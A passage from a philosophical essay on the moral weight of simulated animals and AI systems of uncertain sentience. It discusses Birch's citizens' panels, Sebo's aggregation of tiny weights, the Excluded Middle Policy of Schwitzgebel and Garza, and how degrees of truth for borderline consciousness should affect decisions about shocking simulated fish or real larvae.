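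They also doubt that citizens' panels would apply Birch's principles impartially, because panels of humans would probably protect human interests and established customs. If each species were represented in proportion to its numbers, its probability of sentience and its degree of sentience, insects could have about a hundred representatives for every human one. Such a panel might reach very different conclusions about what was proportionate. If simulated fish were represented in the same way, they could soon hold most of the seats, and programmers could change the panel's membership by running more copies.

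This last problem is a reason not to allocate seats by expected weight. But if Birch rejects such calculations, he needs another way to explain why protecting a billion fish is worth more than protecting ten. His framework requires panels to judge whether a precaution is proportionate, but it doesn't specify how the number of creatures should affect that judgment.

The reviewers object to Sebo by combining several claims that he treats as possibly true. If ants have moral standing, all beings with moral standing have an equal stake in life, and their welfare adds up, then it is better for a trolley to hit one human stranger than two ants. The reviewers acknowledge that claims can each be plausible without being plausible together. They also find Sebo's advice to help other creatures while still meeting our own needs surprisingly mild, because if insects' interests vastly outweigh ours, it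 isn't clear why we should still be able to meet our own needs.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humanity deserves much less priority than it usually receives, while the other would rather reject or qualify any principle that implies this. Their argument therefore shows only that anyone who adds up tiny weights must either accept that crude simulations might take priority over people or explain where the addition should stop.

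*A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* argues, without starting from weights, that a decent person notices animals whose sentience is uncertain and is cautious about features of them that may matter morally. This argument gives a programmer a reason not to shock simulated fish casually, but little help in deciding how much to spend on sparing them.

### Refusing to create doubtful cases

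A programmer could avoid many of these calculations by not creating fish of doubtful status. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) recommend considering an "Excluded Middle Policy" of creating only AI systems whose moral status is clear one way or the other. This would keep us from unknowingly enslaving and killing systems that have experiences, and from sacrificing human interests for systems that have none. Joanna Bryson had already defended a one-sided version, in which we should build only robots so simple that using them as slaves would be morally permissible.

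Applied to simulated animals, the policy would probably become Bryson's version. Even the level 5 fish's status is doubtful, because many people give substantial credence to theories on which no program feels anything. The policy may therefore permit only simulated fish that clearly don't matter, and laboratories would lose the detailed emulations that Birch hopes could replace living animals in experiments. Refusing to create fish of doubtful status isn't obviously the cautious choice if the alternative is to shock real larvae.

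The policy also treats degrees of experience differently from doubts about it. If everyone knew that a fish had a thousandth of a larva's moral weight, its status would be low but clear, so the policy would allow a billion of them. A single fish with a 30 per cent chance of full weight would be a doubtful case. The policy removes confusion about what we owe our creations but doesn't limit how much they suffer.

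Schwitzgebel and Garza set such a limit elsewhere in the paper. They compare someone who runs a simulated world to a god, since that person controls the inhabitants' surroundings and even their psychology. They argue that such a person probably has a duty to make sure the inhabitants don't suffer needlessly. A programmer who could lower a simulated fish's capacity for pain without spoiling the experiment would then have a strong reason to do so, whether the pain was certain but slight or unlikely but severe.

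### When there is no fact to discover

Being risk-averse about whether the fish feels the shock, or doing research to find out, makes sense only if there is a fact about whether it does. Epistemicists think there is always such a fact, so they can treat a borderline fish like any other uncertain case. But if there is no such fact, and the claim that the fish feels the shock is true to degree 0.5, that degree is not a probability, so it may be a mistake to multiply the fish's weight by 0.5.

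Multiplying in this way lets concern rise smoothly across the vague zone. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the quantity of experience may depend partly on how unambiguously a system carries out a computation, which would also support this multiplication in some cases. If a fish is a borderline case because it is unclear whether it carries out the right computation, it might contain less experience, which would justify a lower weight.

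Without such a view, the usual case for expected value doesn't apply. A person who makes many separate bets with a 50 per cent chance of success will win about half of them. Someone who makes many decisions about borderline fish won't turn out to be right about half the fish, because no fact settles whether they are right. For the same reason, there is no risk of an unknown disaster, and no later discovery could settle the question. Multiplying by 0.5 is a moral decision about how to treat borderline cases, and it needs a moral argument.

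We could instead ask what would be right on each acceptable cut-off for the word "conscious", which is sometimes enough to decide what to do. For example, a shock that serves no purpose is wrong if the simulated fish is conscious and pointless if it isn't, so we have no reason to give it on any cut-off. But suppose an experiment must shock either 100 simulated fish that are borderline cases of consciousness or 60 living larvae that definitely feel pain. Shocking the fish is worse if they are conscious, and shocking the larvae is worse if the fish aren't. A rule against doing anything that is wrong on some cut-off would therefore forbid both choices, while a rule allowing anything that is acceptable on some cut-off would permit both.

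The lenient rule can permit a series of decisions that together make things worse. Suppose a scientist plans to shock the 100 simulated fish. On Monday she treats the fish as conscious and decides to shock the 60 larvae instead. On Tuesday she treats the fish as not conscious and agrees to shock all 100 of them to spare 40 of the larvae. Each decision is acceptable on some cut-off, but she ends up shocking 100 simulated fish and 20 larvae, which is worse than her original plan wherever the cut-off lies.

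She could have avoided this by giving borderline fish a fixed weight. At a weight of 0.5, the 100 simulated fish count as much as 50 larvae, so she would have kept to her original plan. This is a good reason to use degrees of truth somewhat like probabilities, but it doesn't support 0.5 in particular. She would have been just as consistent at a weight of 0.8, switching to the larvae on Monday and refusing to switch back on Tuesday.

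Refusing to create borderline fish is more attractive when no research could settle their status. But if Birch is right that "conscious" has no single definite meaning, this policy might rule out most simulated animals. In the earlier mouse cortex example, the degree of truth stayed at 0.5 from 30 to 80 per cent fidelity. A programmer who used that degree as a weight would give simulations at 30 and 80 per cent fidelity equal weight. Since the cruder simulation needs less computing, it would have more weight per unit of computing.
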